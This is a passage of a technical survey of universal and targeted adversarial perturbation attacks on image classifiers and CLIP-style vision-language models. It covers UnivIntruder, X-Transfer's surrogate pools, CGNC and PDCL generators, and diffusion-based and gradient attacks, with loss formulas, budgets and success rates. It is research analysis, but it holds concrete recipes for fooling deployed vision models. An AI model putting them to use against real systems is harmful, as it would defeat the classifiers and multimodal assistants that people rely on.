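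4. Embed the distorted photographs and the clean originals, and compute the directional loss $L_j$, including its negative concepts, for each pair.
5. Average the 64 losses and compute the gradient with respect to the pattern.
6. Let the Adam optimiser update the pattern, then clip every value to the budget.

In one line, with $r_j(x_j+\delta)$ as the perturbed image that enters the loss, this is

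$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{Adam}\Big(\nabla_\delta\,\tfrac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64}L_j\Big)\Big).$$

The transformations must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through them. If step 3 rotates a copy by three degrees, the backward pass rotates that copy's gradient back by three degrees before adding it to the others. Each pixel of the pattern then gets the correct gradient, even though all 64 copies are distorted differently.

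The loop runs for 5,000 steps, so CLIP processes 320,000 perturbed photographs in total. The learning rate α is 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an early Adam step moves a pixel by about 0.01, or 2.5/255, and a pixel can cross from one limit of the 32/255 budget to the other in about 25 steps. The published algorithm draws the pattern's starting values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about eight times the budget on that scale, so the first clip would push roughly 90% of the pixels to one limit or the other. The 5,000 steps leave plenty of time to correct these starting values and reverse bad early steps.

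### What the random distortions do

Each photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees, shifted by up to 5% of its size, rescaled by up to 5% and, half the time, mirrored. Three blank rectangles of random size and position also cover parts of it. These changes are mild, but they limit which details the optimiser can use.

A ViT-B/32 model cuts its input into a fixed grid of squares, each 32 pixels wide. Without shifts, the optimiser could place fine detail where this grid makes it most effective, but other networks have a different grid or none. On an image 224 pixels wide, a shift of 5% is about 11 pixels. If some part of the network responds to stripes at one exact position, then averaged over all shifts of up to 11 pixels either way, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 8% of their effect, while stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep about 92%. The gradient therefore favours coarse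 structure that still works after a shift. The blank rectangles similarly discourage patterns that depend on one small area, because such a pattern fails whenever a rectangle covers that area.

Xu and colleagues reran the attack without transformations. The table gives targeted top-1 success (in percent) with and without them on classifiers not used in the attack.

| Dataset and target | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
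|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "ship" | 98.5 → 49.6 | 93.0 → 15.0 | 96.3 → 41.9 | 98.8 → 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100, "bicycle" | 95.3 → 40.9 | 90.9 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 37.0 | 97.4 → 65.4 |
| ImageNet, "hen" | 77.6 → 2.4 | 65.8 → 0.4 | 85.2 → 11.5 | 63.5 → 6.5 |

On ImageNet, the attack almost stops working. On the two CIFAR datasets, its success drops least against victims that share the surrogate's architecture (ViT), which fits the idea that an undistorted pattern depends on features specific to that architecture. But on ImageNet the attack keeps more of its success against MobileNets than against ViTs, so this can't be the full explanation.

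The experiment removed all five transformations at once, so it doesn't show whether the shifts or the rectangles matter most. The size of the drop may also be specific to this attack's directional loss, which could reward even a very weak pattern if nothing distorted the images. Huang and colleagues use plain similarity without random distortions, and their patterns still transfer to other CLIP models, so other text-guided attacks may depend much less on distortions.

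### The price of a fainter pattern

All these results use a budget of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, lowering the budget to 24/255 reduces average success only from 96.3% to 92.9%, and 16/255 still gives 71.1%. Success falls more on ImageNet. Averaged over seven families of classifiers, top-1 success falls from 69.7% at 32/255 to 30.4% at 16/255, and top-5 success falls from 95.5% to 68.0%.

Xu and colleagues also showed perturbed images to ten volunteers who knew the field. At 32/255, the volunteers could usually see the pattern and rated about a third of the images as abnormal. At 16/255, they rated nearly all images as normal and saw no perturbation in 64.5% of them. So on ImageNet, the high success rates come from patterns that people can often see.

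An attacker who can send the victim model some queries can also use a faint universal pattern as the starting point for a search on each image. Xu and colleagues tried this with an existing method that flips the signs of a few perturbation values at a time and checks the returned label. Against a ResNet-50 at 16/255, starting from the pattern reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so a minority of difficult images must account for most of the average. The search gives each image its own perturbation, so the result is no longer universal.

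### Replacing the surrogate

To test how much of the success is due to CLIP itself, Xu and colleagues repeated the ImageNet attack with ImageBind and SigLIP, two other encoders that place images and texts in a shared space. SigLIP's training scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. Average top-1 success over the seven families was 69.7% with CLIP, 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP.

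Most of the gap between CLIP and ImageBind comes from attacks on ViT classifiers, where the success rate was 63.4% with CLIP, 39.4% with ImageBind and 14.7% with SigLIP. Without ViTs, the average success rates are 70.7%, 69.2% and 57.6%, respectively. ImageBind was a better surrogate than CLIP on VGG networks and MobileNets.

Xu and colleagues conclude that CLIP's alignment of images and text is particularly effective for this attack. The experiment can't isolate that property, because the surrogates also differ in training data and architecture, and the test covers only one target class. ImageBind builds on a CLIP embedding space, so it isn't independent evidence either. It seems safer to conclude that the method doesn't depend on one particular model, but the choice of model can change the result by almost 20 points.

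### Drawing surrogates from a pool

An attacker who can't tell in advance which encoder will transfer best can use several. Using several models also improved targeted transfer in the 2016 experiments by Liu and colleagues. Each extra encoder adds computation, because it processes every batch and returns its own gradient.

X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, keeps a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders but uses only 4, 8 or 16 of them in each step. The smallest pool contains four ResNets, four ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design) and eight vision transformers of two sizes. The larger pools add bigger transformers, and the largest also includes compact models. The encoders differ in their training data too, but the pool of 64 includes several pairs of snapshots that differ only by one pass through the same data, so it is less varied than 64 separately trained encoders would be.

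To choose encoders, the method uses a rule from the study of multi-armed bandits. The name refers to a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the available plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested. In X-Transfer each encoder is a machine, and its payout is high when the pattern does *not* yet fool it. The score of encoder $i$ is

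$$\mathrm{score}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is the encoder's running payout, $n_i$ is the number of times the method has chosen it, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. The square root is a bonus for encoders that the method has seldom tried.

For an untargeted pattern, the reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed and the clean photograph. A value near 1 means the pattern has hardly affected the encoder. The table shows an invented example in which the method, after 100 choices, picks two encoders from a pool of four.

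| Encoder | Running similarity | Times chosen | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.70 | 40 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| C | 0.60 | 30 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| D | 0.35 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.31 |

The method picks D because it has seldom tried D, and B because B is the hardest to fool. It then averages their two losses and takes one signed and clipped step. Suppose B's similarity on this batch is 0.60. If each new value counts for a tenth of the running average, B's average falls from 0.70 to 0.69, and its bonus shrinks as well. The method therefore becomes less likely to pick an encoder as the pattern gets better at fooling it.

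The bonuses shrink over time, so the rewards increasingly determine which encoders the method chooses. The attack makes one pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024, which takes about 1,250 steps. With four encoders per step, that is about 5,000 choices. By the end of the pass, an encoder chosen 200 times has the same score as one chosen about 460 times whose similarity is 0.1 higher. Vision transformers made up most of the ten encoders chosen most often from the pool of 64, which Huang and colleagues attribute to vision transformers being harder to fool.

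For targeted patterns, high similarity to the target text means success, so the rule should be reversed and the reward should be the negative of that similarity. Huang and colleagues describe this intention, but they also write that the loss itself serves as the reward in both cases, so the exact rule behind the targeted results is unclear.

### How much does the selection rule matter?

The selection rule matters much less than using a pool. Huang and colleagues measure untargeted success as the relative loss of accuracy, so a drop from 70% to 21% counts as 70% success. Averaged over eight datasets and nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, a pattern from a single surrogate scored 48.4%. With the pool of 16, random selection scored 66.9% and the bandit rule 69.2%. A simpler rule, which picks at random half of the time and otherwise follows the payouts, scored 69.0%.

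In X-Transfer, selecting surrogates at random already provides 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained over a single surrogate. This suggests that the reward used to choose surrogates isn't the main driver of the method's success, although Huang and colleagues say it is. They don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the remaining 2.3 points are.

The attacker samples encoders in the same way as photographs, and the number sampled per step also has little effect. Using one per step worked nearly as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. This makes sense because the pattern carries over from one step to the next. Over 1,250 small steps, each encoder is used about 78 times on average, so the pattern still has to work on all of them.

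A pool doesn't help with every loss, however. ETU, an earlier universal attack with a loss designed for CLIP, scored 49.8% with one surrogate and 48.2% with the pool of 16. The plain similarity loss scored about the same with one surrogate and gained 20 points with the pool. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that a generic loss is essential for scaling. That is plausible, but they compared only these two losses.

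Replacing ImageNet photographs with MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, lowered the score modestly, from 69.2% to 65.4%. Huang and colleagues also tested four encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on aerial and satellite images. The resulting patterns looked like such images even when the attack used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the encoders seem to determine most of what appears in the pattern. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhang, Benz and colleagues that unrelated photographs work about as well as the victim model's own training images.

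### Targeted results with a whole sentence

For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues chose ten target texts, among them "A great white shark flying over a bridge." They computed patterns at ε = 12/255 and applied each one to every image in eight test collections. In this zero-shot test, they added the target text to the collection's class names as an extra class and counted the attack as successful if the perturbed image was closer to the target text than to any class name. The table gives top-1 targeted success in percent, averaged over the ten texts and the same nine encoders.

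| Test images | Original classes | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 10 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 79.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 44.2 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 53.7 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
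| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50.1 | 56.0 | 57.2 |
| Average | | 75.8 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

The first doubling of the pool adds 3.9 points on average, and the second adds only 0.7. This may be because many of the added encoders are closely related to the others and so add little variety.

Fewer classes make the test easier because the target has to be closer to the perturbed image than every other class name. Suppose each other name had a 0.1% chance of being closer, independently of the rest. The attack would then succeed 99% of the time with 10 other names but only 37% of the time with 1,000. Real class names aren't independent, so the decline in practice is less regular.

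The number of classes isn't the only factor. CIFAR-100 and Food-101 have almost the same number but differ by 20 points, and STL-10 scores lower than CIFAR-100 despite having only ten classes. Resolution is a likely reason. CIFAR photographs are 32 pixels wide and the pattern is 224, so the attacker must enlarge the photographs before adding it. Enlarging blurs them, which leaves CLIP with little fine detail from the photograph compared with the sharp pattern. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels wide, and Food-101 photographs are larger still.

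The results also don't show that the pattern conveys the whole sentence. To beat ten names such as "ship" and "frog", an image only has to be closer to a flying shark than to any of them. None of the competing texts describes something similar, such as a shark under a bridge. Because the test requires little precision, it doesn't rule out the hypothesis that precise targets transfer poorly. Patterns from the same attack also influence the captions that larger models write, and captions are a better test of how much of a sentence a pattern conveys.

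The 57.2% on ImageNet and UnivIntruder's 30.4% at 16/255 don't show that X-Transfer is the stronger attack, because the test conditions differed. UnivIntruder's target was an ordinary ImageNet class with close rivals such as "rooster", and its victims were classifiers that had never processed text. X-Transfer's victims were all CLIP-style encoders, and some were closely related to models in the pool. For example, every pool and the set of victims include a model trained with the CLIPA recipe on the DataComp collection. The victims are unseen only in the sense that Huang and colleagues excluded those exact models from the pools.

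### Universal methods from 2026

Some newer universal attacks on vision-language models change the text as well as the image. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) combines one image pattern at 12/255 with one substitute word inserted into every caption. This untargeted attack pushes each photograph away from its own caption, so that a search no longer returns the right match.

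To keep the image pattern from overfitting the surrogate model, the method combines three gradients: the current one, the one from the previous step, and an estimate from a few trial steps ahead. The look-ahead adds little to ordinary momentum, which uses only past gradients. Against a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14), the full attack spoiled 61.8% of image-to-text searches, compared with 59.8% with ordinary momentum and 39.3% with neither.

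Their tests of each half of the attack alone are more relevant to image patterns. The image pattern alone, computed on a CLIP surrogate, caused 67.4% of image-to-text searches to fail on a CLIP ResNet-50, but only 20.3% on ALBEF, a vision-language model with a different design and training objective. On ALBEF, the substitute word alone caused 58.0% of text-to-image searches to fail, and the image pattern alone 21.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that transfer works best between models with similar training objectives, which is another reason to treat X-Transfer's results on nine CLIP-style encoders as the favourable case.

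*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that take several images at once. Its example is an attacker who places adverts on a web page but controls neither the other images nor their order. LAMP computes a small, fixed set of patterns using an open multimodal language model, rather than CLIP alone, as the surrogate. One part of its loss makes the model's processing of the clean images depend more on the perturbed ones, so the attack disrupts that processing too. LAMP is also untargeted, since it only lowers the probability of the correct answer.

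*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) proposes a targeted method that computes an image pattern and a text perturbation that should together make a model output a preset text. The method queries the victim model instead of using a surrogate, and estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when it adds random noise to the perturbation.

Fang and colleagues' description of this attack is incomplete. They state that the attacker can't obtain the victim model's confidence scores, yet their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model outputs the target text. They also perturb the text by adding a vector to the model's internal text embedding, which an outside user normally can't change.

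The results also call for caution. On LLaVA, clean images score 0.36 on average, which would be strange if the score were the share of outputs that match a preset text. With MSCOCO images, the method beats the better of two rival attacks by exactly 0.050 on each of four tasks for three of the four models. Measured differences are rarely this uniform, so these numbers are weak evidence for targeted universal attacks until someone reproduces them.

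## Generators that take the class name as input

Some attacks feed the class name into a perturbation generator, whereas UnivIntruder and X-Transfer use it in the loss, with CLIP as the surrogate model. In the generator attacks, CLIP's text encoder turns the name into an embedding, the generator combines the embedding with a photograph to produce a perturbation, and an ordinary image classifier supplies the loss. The perturbation depends on the photograph, so these attacks are universal only in that one generator serves all images. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presented the main example, a generator called CGNC.

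### From one network per class to one for many

The simplest targeted generator has a single target built into its weights. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained such generators with a method called TTP. They argued that class boundaries differ too much between models to be a good guide, so TTP doesn't use the target's label at all. Training instead makes a classifier's outputs for perturbed images resemble its outputs for 1,300 photographs of the target class. If $p$ and $q$ are the two output distributions, the main term of the loss is

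$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the distributions are equal. Generators trained on a VGG19 network made an unfamiliar WideResNet output the chosen class for 32.6% of ImageNet validation images.

The drawback is that training and storage grow with the number of classes. TTP trains each generator for 20 passes over 50,000 photographs, so covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require processing a billion photographs, counting repeats, and storing 1,000 networks.

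Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, had already trained a single network for all classes. Their network, MAN, takes the photograph and a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the target's position and 0 everywhere else. MAN's patterns transferred mainly between similar networks, even when it was trained with a single fixed target. When transferred from VGG16, the patterns from its better-transferring version reached 86% on the closely related VGG19 but less than 1% on ResNet-152.

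C-GSP (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*) passes the one-hot vector through a small network before combining it with the image features. A single generator works well for a limited number of classes, but its success falls as the number grows, so the researchers trained 20 generators with 50 classes each to cover all of ImageNet. They grouped dissimilar classes because similar ones interfered with each other during training. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and random targets from all 1,000 classes, top-1 targeted success averaged 29.1% on six classifiers not used in the attack. None of the per-image attacks in the same test exceeded 4.7% on any of the six.

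A one-hot vector identifies a class without describing it. The vector for "hen" is as far from "rooster" as from "truck", so the generator has to learn everything about the target from the surrogate classifier. Fang, Kong and colleagues wanted to get some of that knowledge from CLIP.

### How CGNC turns a prompt into a pattern

CGNC produces a pattern in five steps:

1. CLIP's text encoder converts the prompt "a photo of a {class}" into an embedding $e_t$ of 512 numbers.
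2. A few trainable layers, which the paper calls a purifier, reduce the embedding to 16 numbers.
3. The encoder turns the photograph into a grid of image features and attaches the same 16 numbers to every position in the grid. It repeats this as it shrinks the grid.
4. The decoder enlarges the grid into a pattern, with two cross-attention layers that bring back the full 512-number embedding.
5. A tanh function limits the pattern to the budget.

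To train the generator $G_w$ with weights $w$, the attacker pairs photographs $x$ with random target classes $c$, adds the patterns, and feeds the results to the surrogate classifier $f$:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+G_w(x,e_t)),\,c\big)\Big].$$

The loss ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy. Training changes only the generator's weights and doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, whereas the attack by Xu and colleagues uses CLIP to evaluate every perturbed image. This difference limits CGNC's targets, because its surrogate must have an output for every class used in training. An ordinary ImageNet classifier therefore can't be used to train CGNC towards "A great white shark flying over a bridge."

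The cross-attention layer computes

$$Q=z_tW_q,\quad K=e_tW_k,\quad V=e_tW_v,\qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V ,$$

where $z_t$ holds the decoder's image features, the matrices $W$ are trainable and $d$ is the length of each query and key. Cross-attention usually gives each position in the image a choice among several text vectors, one per word. The softmax turns the match between the position's query and each word's key into a weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

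CGNC, however, has only one text vector per image, and a softmax over a single entry is always 1. If each image attends only to its own text, the output is therefore $e_tW_v$ at every position, whatever the photograph contains. On this reading, the layer gives the decoder a second route to the full embedding, around the bottleneck of 16 numbers, rather than matching parts of the text to parts of the picture. Taken literally, the printed dimensions would let an image attend to the targets of other images in its batch, but this is presumably a notation error.

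The last step, borrowed from C-GSP, converts the decoder's raw output $o$ into $\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(o)$. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε. With ε = 16/255, a raw value of 0.5 becomes 7.4/255 and a raw value of 3 becomes 15.9/255. Clipping would enforce the same limit, but its gradient is zero for any value beyond the limit. The gradient of tanh shrinks gradually, so training can still correct extreme values.

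### Success on unfamiliar classifiers

Fang, Kong and colleagues trained CGNC for ten passes over ImageNet's training set and compared it with C-GSP. The table shows top-1 targeted success rates in percent, averaged over eight target classes, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with perturbations limited to 16/255.

| Surrogate | Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | Average |
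|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | C-GSP | – | 45.3 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 57.3 | 41.9 | 48.5 | 44.3 |
| | CGNC | – | 57.8 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-152 | C-GSP | 34.9 | 33.2 | 18.4 | – | 62.6 | 41.4 | 44.6 | 39.2 |
| | CGNC | 56.0 | 50.4 | 32.3 | – | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |

The 21.46-point gain from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from a smaller test on 1,000 images, where CGNC scored 85.66% and C-GSP 64.20%. The two scores seem to belong to different victim models, because Yang, Dong and colleagues had reported C-GSP's 64.2% for DenseNet-201. The gain still holds up, since CGNC leads by 24.1 points on DenseNet-121 in the larger test. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the same apparent mix-up inflates CGNC's lead on DenseNet-121, which is 16.6 points in the smaller test and 8.6 in the larger one.

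The published scores for C-GSP also disagree on other victims. For attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the C-GSP paper reports 66.9%, while Fang, Kong and colleagues report 46.6% for the same method. CGNC's score in the same test, 59.4%, falls between the two. The teams may have used different copies of the victim network. Comparisons within one team's tests are safer, and CGNC consistently scores higher in those.

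CGNC still outperforms C-GSP when the patterns are fainter, although both attacks weaken quickly. In transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, CGNC's success rate falls from 63.4% at 16/255 to 46.3% at 12/255 and 21.5% at 8/255, while C-GSP's falls from 45.9% to 32.1% and 15.5%. CGNC also needs a lot of training data. Using a quarter of the ImageNet training set cuts its average success rate with a ResNet-152 surrogate from 58.4% to 37.9%.

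### Does the meaning of the text matter?

Fang, Kong and colleagues attribute CGNC's lead to the information CLIP encodes about the target class. To test this, they replaced the text with one-hot labels and also removed other parts of the network. The table below uses ResNet-152 as the surrogate and again gives top-1 targeted success in percent for eight classes at 16/255.

| Version of CGNC | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-201 |
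|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.4 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 82.7 |
| One-hot labels instead of text | 50.6 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 73.4 |
| Text, no cross-attention | 56.6 | 54.3 | 49.7 | 76.0 |
| One-hot labels, no cross-attention | 56.6 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 74.7 |
| Text, no purifier | 49.8 | 47.8 | 44.2 | 71.1 |

Text beats one-hot labels by 9 to 13 points in the full network, but by only 0.1 to 3.2 points without cross-attention, so text helps mainly when the decoder has access to the full embedding. Removing the purifier while keeping the text hurts slightly more than removing the text, so the benefit depends heavily on how the network processes the embedding.

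With a fixed list of eight classes, the extra information that 512 numbers can hold compared with a one-hot label can't fully explain the gap. When a layer multiplies a one-hot vector by its weight matrix, it picks out one row of weights, which training can set freely. The layer could therefore learn the same eight outputs that it would have computed from CLIP's embeddings.

The two kinds of input do affect training differently. One-hot vectors don't overlap, but eight embeddings of "a photo of a ..." probably share a large common component, because CLIP places texts in one region of its space. An update for one target therefore also changes the output for the others, which may help the network learn features that all targets need. This effect doesn't depend on the meaning of the embeddings, since eight random vectors with a common component would also produce it.

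A better test would be to shuffle the names, for example by giving the generator the embedding of "fig" whenever the target is "barometer". If the attack's success rate stayed the same, the names' meaning would be irrelevant. The published ablations don't include this test, so they show that CLIP embeddings work better than one-hot labels as input to this network, but not why.

Another way to test whether the generator uses the meaning of class names is to give it names absent from training. If it has learned how embeddings relate to visual features, a new name should work at least partly. Fang, Kong and colleagues trained CGNC on every class they targeted, but *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) retrained it on 200 ImageNet classes and targeted the other 800. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 3.7% of images against VGG19 itself and on 0.2%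 to 1.7% against eight other classifiers. C-GSP stayed at or below 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing.

On classifiers trained on other datasets, CGNC did no better than chance in most cases. It scored about 0.5% on 200 bird species and about 10% on the ten classes of STL-10. Gonçalves and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and may not have tuned CGNC carefully, but poor tuning alone probably doesn't explain such low scores.

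The small excess over chance on ImageNet suggests that some meaning carries over to new names. The measure may also understate this. If a generator trained on "hen" but not "rooster" makes a picture look like a hen when given "rooster", it has used the meaning of the word, but the attempt counts as a failure. An attacker can give CGNC any text as input, but the attack works reliably only for names CGNC was trained on.

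### Specialising the generator in one class

An attacker who targets only one class can train the finished generator further with that class's prompt. Fang, Kong and colleagues did this for five more passes over the data, but the attack then succeeded less often for some classes. They attributed the drop to overfitting, in which the patterns concentrated too much on particular regions of the image.

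To address this, masked fine-tuning blanks out random patches of the pattern during the extra training, with a mask ratio of 0.2. Like the blank rectangles in UnivIntruder, the masks stop the pattern from relying on one small area. The next table gives the top-1 targeted success rate, in percent, on classifiers other than the surrogate, averaged over the same eight classes.

| Surrogate | CGNC, one network for all eight | Plain fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
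|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 68.8 |

Masking accounts for more than half of the total gain in both rows. With masking, only one of the 16 combinations of class and surrogate finished below where it started, by about two points. In the same tests, eight separate TTP generators averaged 31.1% with Inception-v3 and 60.1% with ResNet-152. After fine-tuning, each network has only one target, so the text input is constant and no longer selects the target. Its remaining benefit comes from the weights that fine-tuning started from.

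Fang, Kong and colleagues also claim that CGNC takes much less computation to train than TTP. For eight classes, TTP takes 160 epochs, 20 for each generator, while CGNC takes 50, ten for the initial training and five to fine-tune it for each class. But a CGNC epoch covers the full training set of 1.28 million photographs, while Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 per epoch for TTP. Training eight TTP generators as originally published therefore takes 8 million photographs, and training the fine-tuned CGNCs takes 64 million.

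CGNC reduces training when there are many targets. Five CGNC networks with 200 class names each would cover all of ImageNet after processing 64 million photographs during training, compared with a billion for TTP. However, these networks would not be fine-tuned, and each would handle 25 times as many classes as the networks in the tables above.

### Text in the training loss of an untargeted generator

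PDCL-Attack, from *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024), also uses a generator, but the text is part of the training loss, where it helps push the image away from its true class. The attack is designed to be untargeted, so the generator takes only a photograph as input.

Let $x'$ be the perturbed photograph, $a$ its CLIP embedding, $t_{\text{true}}$ the text embedding of its true class, and $t_{\text{far}}$ the text embedding least similar to the clean photograph among 16 randomly chosen classes. With $f_k$ for features from a middle layer of an ordinary surrogate classifier, the loss is

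$$L=\cos\big(f_k(x'),f_k(x)\big)+\|a-t_{\text{far}}\|^2+\max\big(0,\;1-\|a-t_{\text{true}}\|\big)^2 .$$

The first term makes the surrogate's features for the perturbed photograph differ from those for the clean one. The second pulls the perturbed photograph towards an unrelated class name, and the third pushes it away from the true class name.

The third term may have little effect. CLIP embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and the distance is below 1 only if the similarity is above 0.5. Photographs and their own class names typically have much lower similarities. Zhang, Jha and colleagues, for example, measured an average of 0.29 with ImageBind. At that similarity the distance is 1.19, so the third term is zero before the generator has changed anything. If the training code matches the printed formula, the true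 class name would rarely affect the result, although Yang, Jeong and Yoon present it as an important part of the method.

The tests used a budget of 10/255 and nine classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. Average accuracy was about 91% on clean images. An earlier attack that uses only the surrogate term reduced it to 51.1%. The attack with the CLIP terms reduced it to 46.7% with the prompt "a photo of a [class]" and to 43.9% with a learned prompt. The learned prompt replaces the words around the class name with 16 vectors, which the attackers tune beforehand so that CLIP classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately.

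The drop in accuracy from 51.1% to 46.7% doesn't isolate the effect of text, because the CLIP terms also add CLIP's image encoder as a second surrogate, and using more surrogates helps transfer even without text. Comparing prompts is a better test, since only the text changes. Five handwritten prompts gave accuracies between 46.1% and 47.8%, and the learned prompt beat the best of them by 2.2 points. Better text embeddings therefore seem to help the attack, but the most effective prompt used learned vectors that don't correspond to real words. Fang, Kong and colleagues suggest that learned prompts might also improve CGNC.

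### Diffusion models in place of a text vector

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 connect text to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Dual-Flow* (2025) feeds the CLIP embedding of the same "a photo of a {class}" prompt into a pretrained diffusion model through cross-attention. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) runs the class name through parts of Stable Diffusion 2, a public text-to-image model, and uses the model's internal representation, a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, in place of the CLIP embedding. Its generator, 2D-TGAF, combines this grid with the features of the photograph.

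They argue that a single vector has no spatial layout, so the resulting patterns lack details such as the pointer of a barometer. To show that details matter, they masked the buttons in a photograph of a trench coat, and a classifier then labelled it "lab coat". Adding more patches with sea lion features to an image made the label "sea lion" more likely.

These examples support the claim that classifiers depend on details, but they don't show that using a text vector loses those details. When the list of classes is fixed, the vector only has to identify the target, and the generator's weights can store what a barometer looks like. Liu, Peng and colleagues report that 2D-TGAF has higher success than earlier multi-target attacks on ImageNet, but it also masks parts of the pattern during training, as CGNC's fine-tuning does. The input to 2D-TGAF is also closer to a rough picture of the target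 than to a description of it.

Other diffusion attacks don't limit pixel changes. *VENOM* (2025) generates a new image from a text prompt and a target label. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) modifies an existing image using the victim model's output probabilities. One version steers the diffusion model towards the class that the victim currently ranks second, so the attacker doesn't choose the target in advance.

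## Comparison with attacks that use class labels

Most research on targeted transfer uses an ordinary classifier with the same classes as the victim, rather than CLIP or text. The target is one of the classifier's numbered outputs, such as class 8 ("hen") in ImageNet. The C-GSP generator works this way, as do many gradient attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. These gradient attacks have improved a lot since 2016, when at most 4% of the perturbations that Liu and colleagues computed on a single surrogate produced the chosen label on another network.

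### Gradient attacks on single images

Modern versions add three things to the projected gradient step. They randomly resize and pad the perturbed photograph before it enters the surrogate, blur the gradient with a fixed kernel $K$, and keep a running sum of past gradients, called momentum. With $r$ for the random resizing, one step is

$$g\leftarrow g+K*\nabla_\delta L\big(r(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

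The resizing and blur stop the perturbation from relying on exact pixel positions, much as the random distortions do in UnivIntruder. Momentum keeps one unusual gradient from reversing the direction of a pixel's update.

For years, researchers ran these attacks for only a few steps. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that this made the attacks look weaker than they are. Given enough steps, simple attacks transferred surprisingly well without extra data or model training. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarises the paper as concluding that earlier tests had overstated the difficulty of targeted transfer. At a budget of 16/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel can reach its limit in eight steps, so most of a 200-step run goes to rearranging a pattern that already uses the full budget.

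Zhao and colleagues also replaced the loss. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$. For the target class $t$, the two losses have these derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{Logit}}}{\partial z_t}=-1\quad\text{with}\quad L_{\text{Logit}}=-z_t .$$

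Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy derivative is only a five-hundredth of its size at a probability of 0.5. The Logit derivative never shrinks. Since the sign step ignores a gradient's overall size, shrinking might seem harmless, but it matters when the attack uses momentum. The large gradients from the first few steps dominate the running sum, and later ones barely change it. (Rescaling each gradient before adding it would reduce this effect.)

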